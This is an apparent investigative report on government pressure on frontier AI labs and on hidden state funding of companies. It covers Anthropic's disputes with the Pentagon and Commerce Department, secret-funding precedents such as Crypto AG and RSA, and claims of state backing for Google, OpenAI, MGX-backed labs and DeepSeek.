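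Breaking Defense read the message to the AI industry as "Uncle Sam wants you — unless you're Anthropic", and noted that the exceptions could let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos. The administration does not have complete control over its relationship with Anthropic if it needs an exception for a company it wants to exclude.

On surveillance, the memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" activities and requires respect for civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC calls this "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The rule does not address Anthropic's objection that some dangerous surveillance is lawful because lawmakers never anticipated AI.

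The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September, which may say more about how agencies should handle the labs.

### Early access to new models

Trump had signed the executive order on early access on 2 June, three days before the memorandum. Under the order, the NSA runs classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence, and its director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". A lab may consult officials about a model still in development and give them access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The government can therefore see a model before any outside company does. Pillsbury notes that the order provides for protecting the lab's confidential information and intellectual property.

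The order creates no licence or permit requirement, so a lab can legally decline. The industry also seems to have influenced the government in this case. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

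Lawyers still advised the labs to take the request seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider building the 30 days into their release plans, and says the order could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as "voluntary in form" but backed by substantial institutions.

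The Commerce Department already had its own testing scheme, run by CAISI, which has agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Their agreements give the centre access to major new models before and after release, and provide for joint research on how to test models and reduce their risks. They don't give the centre power to stop a release. But the department also administers export controls, which a lab would presumably consider before refusing to let the centre test its models.

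### Mythos, Fable and export controls

Export controls turned out to be the government's quickest way to stop a product, but they were not why Anthropic first limited access to Mythos. The company announced the model on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes those briefings and Anthropic's later decision to extend access to government partners, but mentions no order to keep the model from the public. Officials may have encouraged the company's caution, but they were keen to use Mythos themselves. The NSA and NASA reportedly began deploying it within weeks, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation in court.

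The government caused the suspension in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, according to Fortune. US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country.

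Anthropic reportedly could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The department withdrew the directive after 18 days, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

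In public, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). This response was much milder than its two lawsuits against the Pentagon. Part of the reason may be that the directive stopped sales to every customer at once, so the company had far more to gain from a quick settlement. The law also favours the government on export controls, because Congress exempted most of these decisions from the rules that let courts overturn an agency's action as arbitrary. Arbitrariness was one of the grounds on which Anthropic beat the Pentagon in California. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but this takes time.

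The Commerce Department can also impose export restrictions on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. This comes closer than any other tool described here to a power to direct a lab in secret. But a restriction is hard to keep secret once a model is on sale, because customers notice when the model disappears.

### Hidden command or open pressure?

The emails, which neither side wrote for the public, strengthen the case that the Pentagon's leaders do not secretly command Anthropic. If they did, they probably would not have spent three months emailing the company to try to change two clauses in a contract, and failed. The dispute is also unlikely to have been staged to hide a closer relationship, because it put the negotiations into a court file and ended in a ruling that the government had violated the Constitution.

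The NSA belongs to the defence department, yet it was working with Mythos while Hegseth's office was trying to remove Claude from the department's systems. A lab can evidently have good relations with one part of the government and terrible relations with another, so the lawsuits are weak evidence about any private understanding between Anthropic and the NSA.

They reveal even less about the other labs. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, and Google followed in April. Both may simply have wanted the business, or agreed with the Pentagon that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. But they had also just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused, and outsiders can't tell whether fear of the same treatment influenced them.

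Some people in the industry told Lin that the fear was real. Trade associations for government contractors reported cancelled contracts and worried that their members could be next, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the risks. They were writing in support of Anthropic, so their predictions deserve some caution. Messages showing that a lab had dropped a safeguard or delayed a model to avoid a dispute with the government would be stronger evidence, but none have become public in these cases.

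Pressure of this kind would be hardest to detect before a model's release. During the 30 days of early access, an official could raise a concern about a model the public has never heard of, and the lab could quietly postpone the release. After watching the Commerce Department take Fable 5 off the market, a lab might do this without being ordered to, which would leave no document for a court or journalist to find.

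## How can payments to a company be kept secret, and how were past cases found out?

A payment leaves records with both the agency and the company, because the agency has to take the money from a budget and the company has to put it in an account. US law often lets both of them withhold these records from the public, but rarely from everyone in Congress.

### The intelligence budget

The government publishes its intelligence budget only as two totals. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $78.1 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $73.3 billion the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this program funds all of the CIA and strategic intelligence work at other agencies, including the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program, which supports military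 operations, received another $30.9 billion. The Pentagon released that figure on 30 October and said all other details would stay classified, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

Even this is fairly recent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, says in *IC Budget* that before 2007 no law required it to publish the first total.

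The two budgets total $109 billion, so a hidden payment to a lab could easily fit inside them. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the first half of 2026, a tenth of its computing bill would have been about $1.8 billion a year, or less than 2% of that total. For 2027 the Pentagon has asked for $50 billion for military intelligence, about 62% more than Congress gave it for 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* explains the increase only by saying that the total is "aligned to strategic priorities". Some of the extra money may be for AI, but outsiders can't tell how much, or whether a lab would get any of it.

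Congress sees much more, because its intelligence committees review the budget in detail. They put their conclusions in classified annexes, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51*, on the intelligence bill for 2026, notes that the committee may not disclose the details. A payment of $1.8 billion would therefore be hard to hide from the committees, but their members could not lawfully tell anyone else about it.

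### Special access programmes

Some classified Pentagon programmes are so sensitive that people need individual approval as well as a security clearance to learn about them. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start one of these "special access programmes" until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress and waited 30 days. The same section requires annual reports on each programme's cost and achievements, although a note in the Code indicates that this requirement lapsed at the end of 2021.

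The defence secretary can leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. That is eight people, or twelve counting the leaders of the two defence appropriations subcommittees separately. This waiver does not cover the 30-day notice.

The U.S. Code has a similar rule for sensitive programmes at agencies that other reporting laws do not cover. These agencies must notify congressional leaders 30 days before starting a programme and brief them before spending anything on it. These laws are much stricter than the practice of the 1940s, when the army hid the atomic bomb project from almost all of Congress.

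### Gaps in the public spending records

Anyone can look up federal contracts on USAspending.gov, but classified ones are missing. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Reporting Data* (2026), agencies must not enter a contract in the government's procurement database if the entry would contain classified information. Agencies can also leave out contracts whose disclosure would compromise national security. The CIA has also claimed an exemption for its unclassified awards, according to Federal News Network's *Massive inconsistencies continue to affect data* (2014).

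Many of the other gaps have nothing to do with secrecy. In *Federal Information Transparency*, Arkin (2026) told a Senate committee that $77.5 billion of Pentagon deals from 2021 to 2025 appeared on another government website but not on USAspending. Arkin is a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The missing deals were other transaction agreements, the type the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Someone who searched only USAspending could miss such an award and wrongly conclude that the government had hidden it.

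The cause is partly a disagreement about the law. The Treasury told the GAO that agencies need not report these agreements to USAspending, while the White House budget office advised agencies to report each agreement as the kind of funding it most resembles. The GAO's *USAspending.gov Data Completeness* also found that 49 of 152 agencies reported nothing to the site. Of those 49, the 25 in the executive branch spent just over $5 billion in 2022, less than 0.1% of the federal total.

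Subcontracts are a more serious problem here, because agencies often reach a lab's models through Palantir or a cloud company. The procurement database doesn't provide subcontracting data, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.6*. USAspending does list payments from a main contractor to others, but Arkin describes those records as incomplete and sometimes absurd. One record listed a payment of $1 quintillion (a million trillion dollars). The GAO estimated that about 70% of awards in one stage of the government's small-business research programmes involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of those it reviewed had any information about them on USAspending.

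### What a listed company can leave out of its books

A publicly traded company must keep accurate books and maintain proper accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act exempts from these duties anyone who cooperates with a national security agency under a specific written directive from the agency's head. The agency head needs presidential authority to issue the directive. It must set out the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless renewed. Every October, the agency head must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of the directives in force during the previous year.

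Congress created the exemption in 1977, in the same law that introduced the accounting duties. The SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977) reproduces an early draft. Its drafters feared that a company doing secret work might otherwise break the law just by keeping that work out of its books or from its accountants. Their version would also have lifted duties concerning false entries and statements to accountants, but the exemption Congress passed mentions only the books and controls. It does not permit a company to defraud its investors.

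In May 2006 President George W. Bush delegated his part in the process to the Director of National Intelligence, John Negroponte, through the Federal Register's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). The timing looked suspicious because the press had recently revealed that telecoms companies were helping the NSA to collect Americans' communications without warrants. The journalist Dawn Kopecki described the power in Marketplace's *Negroponte given power to waive SEC rules* (2006) as an exemption from both reporting and accounting requirements, which is broader than the text of the law. No directive under the section has become public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how often agencies use it.

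A company may not need the exemption. The 1977 draft cites an older rule that lets companies leave classified information out of their public filings. Private companies don't make such filings, and neither Anthropic nor SpaceX published a prospectus until 2026.

Some people at the company would still have to know about classified work, because a firm can't hold classified material without a senior manager and security officers who have clearances. Pentagon auditors with clearances also check the costs of secret contracts. But the rest of the staff, and perhaps much of the board, could remain unaware. The firm's outside accountants might see only a payment from a plausible customer.

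### In-Q-Tel

The CIA can also invest in companies through In-Q-Tel, a non-profit fund it founded in 1999 to find start-ups whose products could help intelligence agencies. The agencies describe a problem, and In-Q-Tel looks for a company that has already solved part of it. In-Q-Tel then typically buys a small stake and pays the company to adapt its product for the agencies. Its investments usually range from about $500,000 to $3 million, and private investors tend to put in far more.

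In-Q-Tel names many of these companies on its website, and its tax returns are public. But in 2016 the Wall Street Journal found that the fund had never announced more than 100 of its roughly 325 investments. Some were secret for security reasons, and others because the start-up did not want people to know about the connection. The newspaper also found that the fund was receiving at least $120 million a year from the government, and that nearly half of its trustees had a financial link to a company it had backed.

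Palantir is In-Q-Tel's best-known success. In-Q-Tel put about $2 million into the company in the mid-2000s, while co-founder Peter Thiel and his fund invested around $30 million. The introduction to the CIA probably helped Palantir more than the money did. For about three years the agency was reportedly Palantir's only customer, and its analysts tested early versions of the software and suggested changes.

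No In-Q-Tel stake in any of the five largest frontier labs is publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since the fund kept about a third of its portfolio undisclosed. Anthropic's prospectus would not necessarily reveal a stake either, because companies only have to name shareholders who own more than 5%. But a stake of the usual size, $3 million, would not have made the CIA an important backer, since it would have been 2.4% of the $124 million Anthropic raised in its first large funding round, in 2021.

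### Five cases of hidden funding

In-Q-Tel is publicly known, even when it doesn't announce an investment. In the following cases, agencies went much further to conceal their role. The sums are not adjusted for inflation.

| Case | Sum | Who knew | Years until exposure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA funding of the National Student Association, from 1952 | More than $3 million | A few of the association's officers each year | 15 | A former employee went to a magazine |
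| CIA and West German ownership of Crypto AG, from 1970 | $5.75 million to buy it | A few managers and several friendly governments | 50 | Journalists obtained secret internal histories |
| The *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, from about 1970 | $350 million to $800 million, depending on the estimate | Hundreds of people, including much of the crew | About 5 | A burglary led to press leaks |
| NSA payments to telecoms companies, from 1985 in one case | $278 million in 2013 | Unknown | Up to 28 | An NSA contractor leaked the budget |
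| The reported NSA contract with RSA, from about 2004 | $10 million | Unknown | About 9 | Two people familiar with the contract spoke to Reuters |

The student association was one of many cultural and research organisations that the CIA funded in the 1950s and 1960s to compete with Soviet-backed groups abroad. Another was the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which published magazines and held conferences for intellectuals. The CIA passed the money to private foundations, some genuine and some little more than a name and an address, which then gave it to the organisations as grants.

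Congressman Wright Patman accidentally exposed part of this network in 1964, when he named several of the CIA's conduits at a public hearing during his investigation of foundations' tax privileges. The story got little attention until 1967, when the magazine *Ramparts* published an account based largely on information from a former fundraiser for the student association. President Johnson then banned covert funding of American educational and voluntary organisations, but the ban did not mention companies.

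A Senate investigation, the Church Committee, later examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations had made between 1963 and 1966. It excluded the three largest foundations, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the grants involved CIA money. CIA money also went into nearly half of these foundations' grants for international activities, and more than a third of those for the physical, life and social sciences.

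Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Its founder had been cooperating privately with American codebreakers since the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company through a Liechtenstein law firm, using shares that did not record the owner's name. The agencies had the machines designed so that they could read customers' messages. The company made a profit from selling these machines to foreign governments.

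By the mid-1970s Crypto AG had more than 250 employees, and only a few of them knew who owned it. Some engineers noticed that the designs were weak, and managers overruled or dismissed them. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the scheme, and held him for nine months. His suspicions helped journalists publish a detailed account in 1995. The company denied the account and stayed in business. The BND had sold its share in 1993 to the CIA, which owned the company until 2018. Proof came only in 2020, when the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained internal histories written by the two agencies.

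The CIA paid for an enormous ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, to lift a Soviet submarine from a depth of about five kilometres in the Pacific. The submarine had sunk in 1968 with nuclear missiles on board. To hide the agency's role, the billionaire Howard Hughes claimed to be building the ship to mine the seabed. Hughes was a good choice because he owned his company outright and had no shareholders to ask questions.

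The ship raised part of the submarine in the summer of 1974. Burglars had broken into one of Hughes's offices a few weeks earlier, and the CIA feared that they had stolen a document about the project. Reporters heard about the project while police and federal agents were looking for the document, and the Los Angeles Times published a first version of the story in February 1975. Los Angeles County then tried to tax Hughes for the ship, and the federal government had to declare that it was the real owner. When a journalist requested records about the affair, the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that they existed. Agencies still use this reply, which lawyers call a "Glomar response", to refuse freedom-of-information requests.

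Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a detailed summary of the $52.6 billion US intelligence budget for 2013. The Washington Post found that it included $278 million to compensate telecoms companies for giving the NSA access to their networks. Later reports identified AT&T as the NSA's partner in one programme dating from 1985. AT&T's revenue in 2013 was about $129 billion, so even if it had received the whole $278 million, the payment would have been only about 0.2% of its revenue.

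Other documents from Snowden showed that the NSA had paid millions of dollars to cover costs at Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Facebook. These companies were handing over users' data under legal orders, so the payments can't have been their main reason for cooperating. The NSA was also spending about $250 million a year on a project that tried, among other things, to influence the design of commercial products to make their encryption easier to break.

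RSA may be an example of such influence. The company sold a toolkit that other firms used to add encryption to their software. Encryption depends on random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make a particular random number generator the toolkit's default. Two cryptographers had pointed out in 2007 that this generator could contain a back door for whoever designed it. RSA denied ever making a contract intended to weaken its products, and said it had regarded the NSA as a trusted adviser.

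RSA had revenue of roughly $310 million a year at the time, so $10 million was about 3%. But according to Reuters, it was more than a third of what the division that sold the toolkit had earned the previous year. Although RSA was publicly traded, it would not have needed a national security exemption to keep the payment secret, because a listed company has to report its reliance on a single customer only when that customer provides at least 10% of its revenue.

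### Discovery, scale and purpose

Governments have therefore funded private bodies in secret, in some cases for decades. Routine disclosure uncovered very little of this funding. Patman's tax inquiry came closest, though he was looking for something else. The agencies had reported the telecoms payments to Congress in the summary that Snowden later leaked, but the members entitled to read it had evidently kept the secret.

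Of the five cases, the *Glomar Explorer* involved the most people and came out fastest, while Crypto AG relied on a small group and stayed secret longest. This fits the common-sense view that secrets are harder to keep when more people are involved, though five cases can't establish it. The sample is also biased because it includes only secrets that came out, so the typical hidden payment may stay secret longer than these did. We also can't tell from these cases how common such payments are.

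The money was usually small compared with the recipients' industry, as at AT&T and RSA. It mattered more where the recipient was small or the field was narrow. The CIA's grants made up a large part of what the smaller foundations spent on international work, and $5.75 million, perhaps $50 million in today's money, was enough to buy one of the world's leading makers of encryption machines. A frontier lab in 2026 is much more like AT&T in this respect, though in its first years it was closer to the student association.

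In each of the five cases, the agency paid for something specific, such as a cover story, a rigged machine or access to cables. In none did it secretly cover most of a large company's ordinary business costs, which is what the strongest claims about AI labs would require. The $10 million RSA contract is probably the more realistic precedent. Anthropic spent that much on computing every 12 hours in 2025, so a payment of that size would not have helped it to train a model. But it might have persuaded a product team, at Anthropic or another lab, to change a default setting.

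## Which AI companies are said to have hidden state backing, and what supports the claims?

Most claims that a government secretly backs an AI company start from a real connection, such as a research grant or a retired general's seat on the board. The inference from that connection to secret funding or control is usually the weakest part of the claim. The best-known example is Google, which owns one of the five largest frontier labs. The claim about Google concerns money that arrived before the company existed.

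### Google and the intelligence agencies

In *How the CIA made Google* (2015), the British investigative journalist Nafeez Ahmed argued that US intelligence agencies had paid for and overseen Sergey Brin's research at Stanford University while he and Larry Page were developing their search engine. Ahmed's main witness was Bhavani Thuraisingham, a computer scientist who had managed the programme that provided the money.

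The programme, Massive Digital Data Systems (MDDS), ran from 1993 to 1999. Its sponsors were the NSA, the CIA's research office and the Community Management Staff, a coordinating office under the director of central intelligence. They wanted better ways to store and search enormous databases. According to Ahmed, the programme had $3 million to $4 million a year for three or four years and supported 15 research efforts, which works out at roughly $600,000 to $1.1 million each.

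Thuraisingham said that one grant went to Brin's supervisor, Jeffrey Ullman, and helped to support Brin for about two years. About every three months, she visited Stanford with a CIA official, Rick Steinheiser, to check on Brin's progress. Brin showed them the search engine at their last meeting, in September 1998, the month he and Page incorporated Google.

She told Ahmed that she and her colleagues "didn't supervise exactly" but did point out problems and suggest ideas. She also thought that Brin's other funding had probably outweighed theirs.

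A 1998 paper by Brin, Motwani and colleagues is better evidence than her memory. *What can you do with a Web in your Pocket?* describes both Google and PageRank, the method of ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. A footnote to Brin's name credits the MDDS programme, along with grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), IBM and Hitachi. Ahmed takes this to mean that the intelligence money came through the grant from the NSF, which funds much of American academic science. But the footnote only lists them, so they could have been separate sources. Either way, Brin himself acknowledged support from an intelligence programme.

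Google told Ahmed that none of Brin's projects were "funded by US Intelligence bodies". Ahmed (2015), in *When Google met the Pentagon*, suspects that the company was relying on the NSF's role as a go-between. That might make the statement technically defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Ullman would not discuss the matter and told Ahmed he was "not going to dignify this nonsense with a denial".

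It is less clear what the intelligence money paid for. Thuraisingham said Brin had worked on "query flocks", a way of putting complicated questions to a large database. Google said Brin was not part of that project, and Ullman denied that Brin had played a significant role in it. Thuraisingham also said Brin had shown her early versions of the search engine, but a student may well show a sponsor work that someone else is funding.

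Most accounts trace the search engine to a different grant. NSF's *On the Origins of Google* (2004) explains that Page became interested in links between web pages while working on a digital library project funded by the NSF and other agencies. Brin, who had an NSF student fellowship, joined him, and the project paid for some of their equipment. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) thank the NSF, NASA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and several companies. Neither account mentions MDDS.

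The NSF had an obvious reason to emphasise its own grant, so its silence proves little. The PageRank patent, *Method for Node Ranking in a Linked Database* (2001), is more informative. It names Page as the only inventor and credits only the library grant. Universities have to declare federal support in their patents, so Stanford evidently thought PageRank had come out of the library project.

Even if MDDS had paid for all of it, the agencies would not have gained control of Google. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* (2011), a university can normally keep the rights to an invention it makes with federal money. The government gets a permanent, free, non-exclusive licence to use the invention and can ask for reports on how the owner is using it. An agency with intelligence powers may insist on different terms to protect its secrets, but Stanford kept the PageRank patent, and the government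 got the right to use PageRank without any say in what Google did with it. Stanford licensed the patent to Google in return for shares, which it later sold for $336 million.

A sponsor can still influence research by choosing which topics to pay for, and the MDDS agencies plainly hoped for useful products. But the programme was hardly covert, since officials invited proposals through an email list in November 1993 and Brin credited it in print.

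Ahmed's summary is much milder than his headline. He calls the funding "modest", says the story is not one of "some grand conspiracy", and attributes much of it to Brin being in the right place at the right time. People who repeat the claim often add, correctly, that the CIA's investment fund, In-Q-Tel, backed Keyhole, the mapping company that became Google Earth, but Google was already a large company when it bought Keyhole in 2004.

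An intelligence programme helped support one of Google's founders as a student, but the evidence does not support the claim that the CIA and NSA created or controlled the company.

### Former officials at OpenAI and Anthropic

Suspicions about OpenAI rest mostly on the people it has recruited. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and to the board's safety and security committee. Nakasone is a retired general who had run the NSA and US Cyber Command until that February. Edward Snowden, whose leaks had exposed the NSA's payments to telecoms companies, wrote on X that there was "only one reason" to make such an appointment and that nobody should ever trust OpenAI's products. OpenAI said it wanted Nakasone's expertise in cybersecurity, which is plausible because foreign intelligence services would want to steal its model weights.

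Before Nakasone joined, Will Hurd, a former congressman who had spent about nine years in the CIA, served on the board from 2021 to 2023 and attracted far less attention than Nakasone did. Other labs have similar connections. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

These appointments would be very likely even if no agency had any secret hold over the companies, because companies that sell to governments routinely recruit retired officials. Amazon, for example, put another former NSA director, Keith Alexander, on its board in 2020. An agency that wanted to control a lab in secret would also have good reason not to send its most famous former director. At Crypto AG, the CIA relied on a few managers whom most of the staff had no reason to suspect. Nakasone's appointment therefore barely changes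 the odds that OpenAI has a secret backer.

Nakasone's appointment could still affect what the company does. A former NSA director knows whom to call in Washington and can explain to the board what officials want. He may also sympathise with his old colleagues when the board discusses a defence contract. Outsiders would rarely see this kind of influence. But Nakasone joined as one of eight directors, all of whom had a legal duty to serve the organisation rather than a former employer.

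Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk six months after the company announced its council of well-connected advisers, so the advisers evidently did not give the Pentagon control of the company or protect the company from the Pentagon.

Some people at the labs have closer government ties than Nakasone, a former official. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve while they still worked for the companies. This creates an obvious conflict of interest if the Army is buying from their employers. But the Army announced the appointments and said it wanted the two men's advice on technology, so this is a poor example of a hidden relationship.

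The labs also employ people with security clearances, which classified work requires. A clearance lets its holder see classified information, which the holder must keep secret for life. The government can investigate holders and withdraw their clearances, but a clearance does not put their ordinary work under an agency's orders. Cleared employees might know about a secret arrangement and be unable to mention it, so their silence is not much evidence that no such arrangement exists.

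Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts show that the labs and their staff are "far more closely integrated" into its AI work than people had understood. The labs do work that closely with the Pentagon, but it had announced those projects, even if it kept many of the details private.

The personnel links are documented, but they do not support the claim that intelligence agencies secretly fund OpenAI or Anthropic, or decide what those companies release.

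### Abu Dhabi's investments

MGX, a fund that Abu Dhabi set up in March 2024 to invest in AI, openly owns shares in several American labs. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the country's president. Critics fear that he could use the investments to obtain technology or influence the labs.

| Lab | MGX's announced investments | Who controls the company |
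|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of the $6.6 billion round of October 2024; a founding investor in the Stargate data-centre venture in January 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors |
| xAI | Part of the $6 billion round of December 2024 and the $20 billion round of January 2026 | Elon Musk, now through SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Helped to lead the $30 billion round of February 2026 | A trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors |

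The shares entitle MGX to part of any profits the labs make, and to the proceeds if it sells them. They do not let MGX choose who runs the companies, because the arrangements in the last column give that power to others. Large private investors often negotiate extra rights, such as access to financial information. OpenAI does not publish its investor agreements, so outsiders can't see which of these rights MGX has there.

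MGX owns 15% of the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, and one of its executives sits on the venture's board. Its position in the AI labs looks weaker.

A company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, had already bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024. The shares reportedly carried no voting rights. Anthropic's leaders had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds.

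Investors' real power may come from the labs' need for more money. In a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff, obtained by Wired, Amodei said he wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf but warned that the prospect of money in later rounds could give the investors "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions. His account of the risk seems fair, and he gave it despite having good reason to play the risk down.

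Data centres are another source of influence. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi being built by the Emirati company G42, which Tahnoon also chairs. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its territory, or seize the chips inside, without owning any shares in the company that uses it. However, the United States can refuse to license the export of those chips, and OpenAI has most of its computing elsewhere.

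Tahnoon may have interests in the United States beyond the announced investments. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company he backed had secretly agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025. The business is not an AI lab, and its spokesman denied that the deal had anything to do with government policy. But the stake stayed out of public view for about a year, so MGX's disclosure of its own investments is not enough to show that Tahnoon's others are public.

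MGX's stakes in the labs are documented. They are minority holdings in companies that other people control, so they do not by themselves support the claim that Abu Dhabi secretly directs the labs.

### How DeepSeek paid for its models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab in Hangzhou, released a model almost as good as OpenAI's best at a much lower stated cost, causing a sharp fall in American technology shares. Some people found the cost too low to believe and concluded that the Chinese state must be paying. Neal Khosla, who runs an American health start-up, claimed without offering evidence that the company was a state "psyop" designed to make American AI unprofitable.

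DeepSeek said that its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. Suspicion centred on DeepSeek's estimate that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research and the cost of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware since it began. High-Flyer managed about $8 billion at the time and had been buying chips for years, so it could plausibly have covered this. The two figures differ mostly because they include different costs, and the gap does not suggest a hidden subsidy.

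The Chinese state became a shareholder in DeepSeek in 2026, when the company raised more than $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round. DeepSeek had gone years without seeking outside capital, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that about $150 million came from the government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion himself.

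The state fund therefore supplied about 2% of the money, which would have bought no more than 0.3% of the company at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Liang owned nearly 90% before the round and probably still owned over 80% afterwards.

The state fund got better terms than other outside investors. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, and could not sell for five years. The fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. These details come from unnamed sources, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not independently verify them.

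A small stake can bring real power in China. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The reports on DeepSeek mention votes and the freedom to sell, but no board seat or veto. Mint also reports that the state fund had once planned to lead the round but ended up with a much smaller part. That would be odd if the government already controlled DeepSeek, though the company may no longer have needed as much of the fund's money.

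The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion. The 0.3% estimate covers only the first round, so the state's combined stake may now be considerably larger.

Other Chinese labs took government money much earlier. In March 2025, funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments totalling about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. This was almost six times Zhipu's 2024 revenue, so state money mattered far more to Zhipu than the $150 million did to DeepSeek. The cities said publicly that they wanted AI companies to settle and grow there, so this was open industrial policy, much like the US government's purchase of shares in Intel.

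State investment in Chinese labs is documented, but the claim that Beijing secretly paid for DeepSeek's early models is unsupported. High-Flyer's funding is enough to explain how they were paid for, and those who make the claim have mostly argued from the models' low price.

### DeepSeek, the army and the party

In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party made more serious allegations about what DeepSeek does for the Chinese state. Its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, accused the company of sending Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile and altering answers to suit the party, and said it had probably copied the abilities of American models. The report also described links between Liang's companies, a state-linked hardware distributor and Zhejiang Lab, a government-backed research institute.

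Some of this is easy to confirm. DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China, and anyone could see its chatbot avoid questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. But Chinese law requires every public chatbot to follow the party's line. The link to China Mobile is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the state owns all three of China's main telecoms operators, so an independent Chinese company would have much the same connections.

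In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the army and the defence industry. The official also said that it had provided services to military research institutions and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get round American export controls on chips.

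DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips. Earlier, in reply to concerns about DeepSeek's handling of data, the Chinese government had said it never requires companies to collect data illegally.

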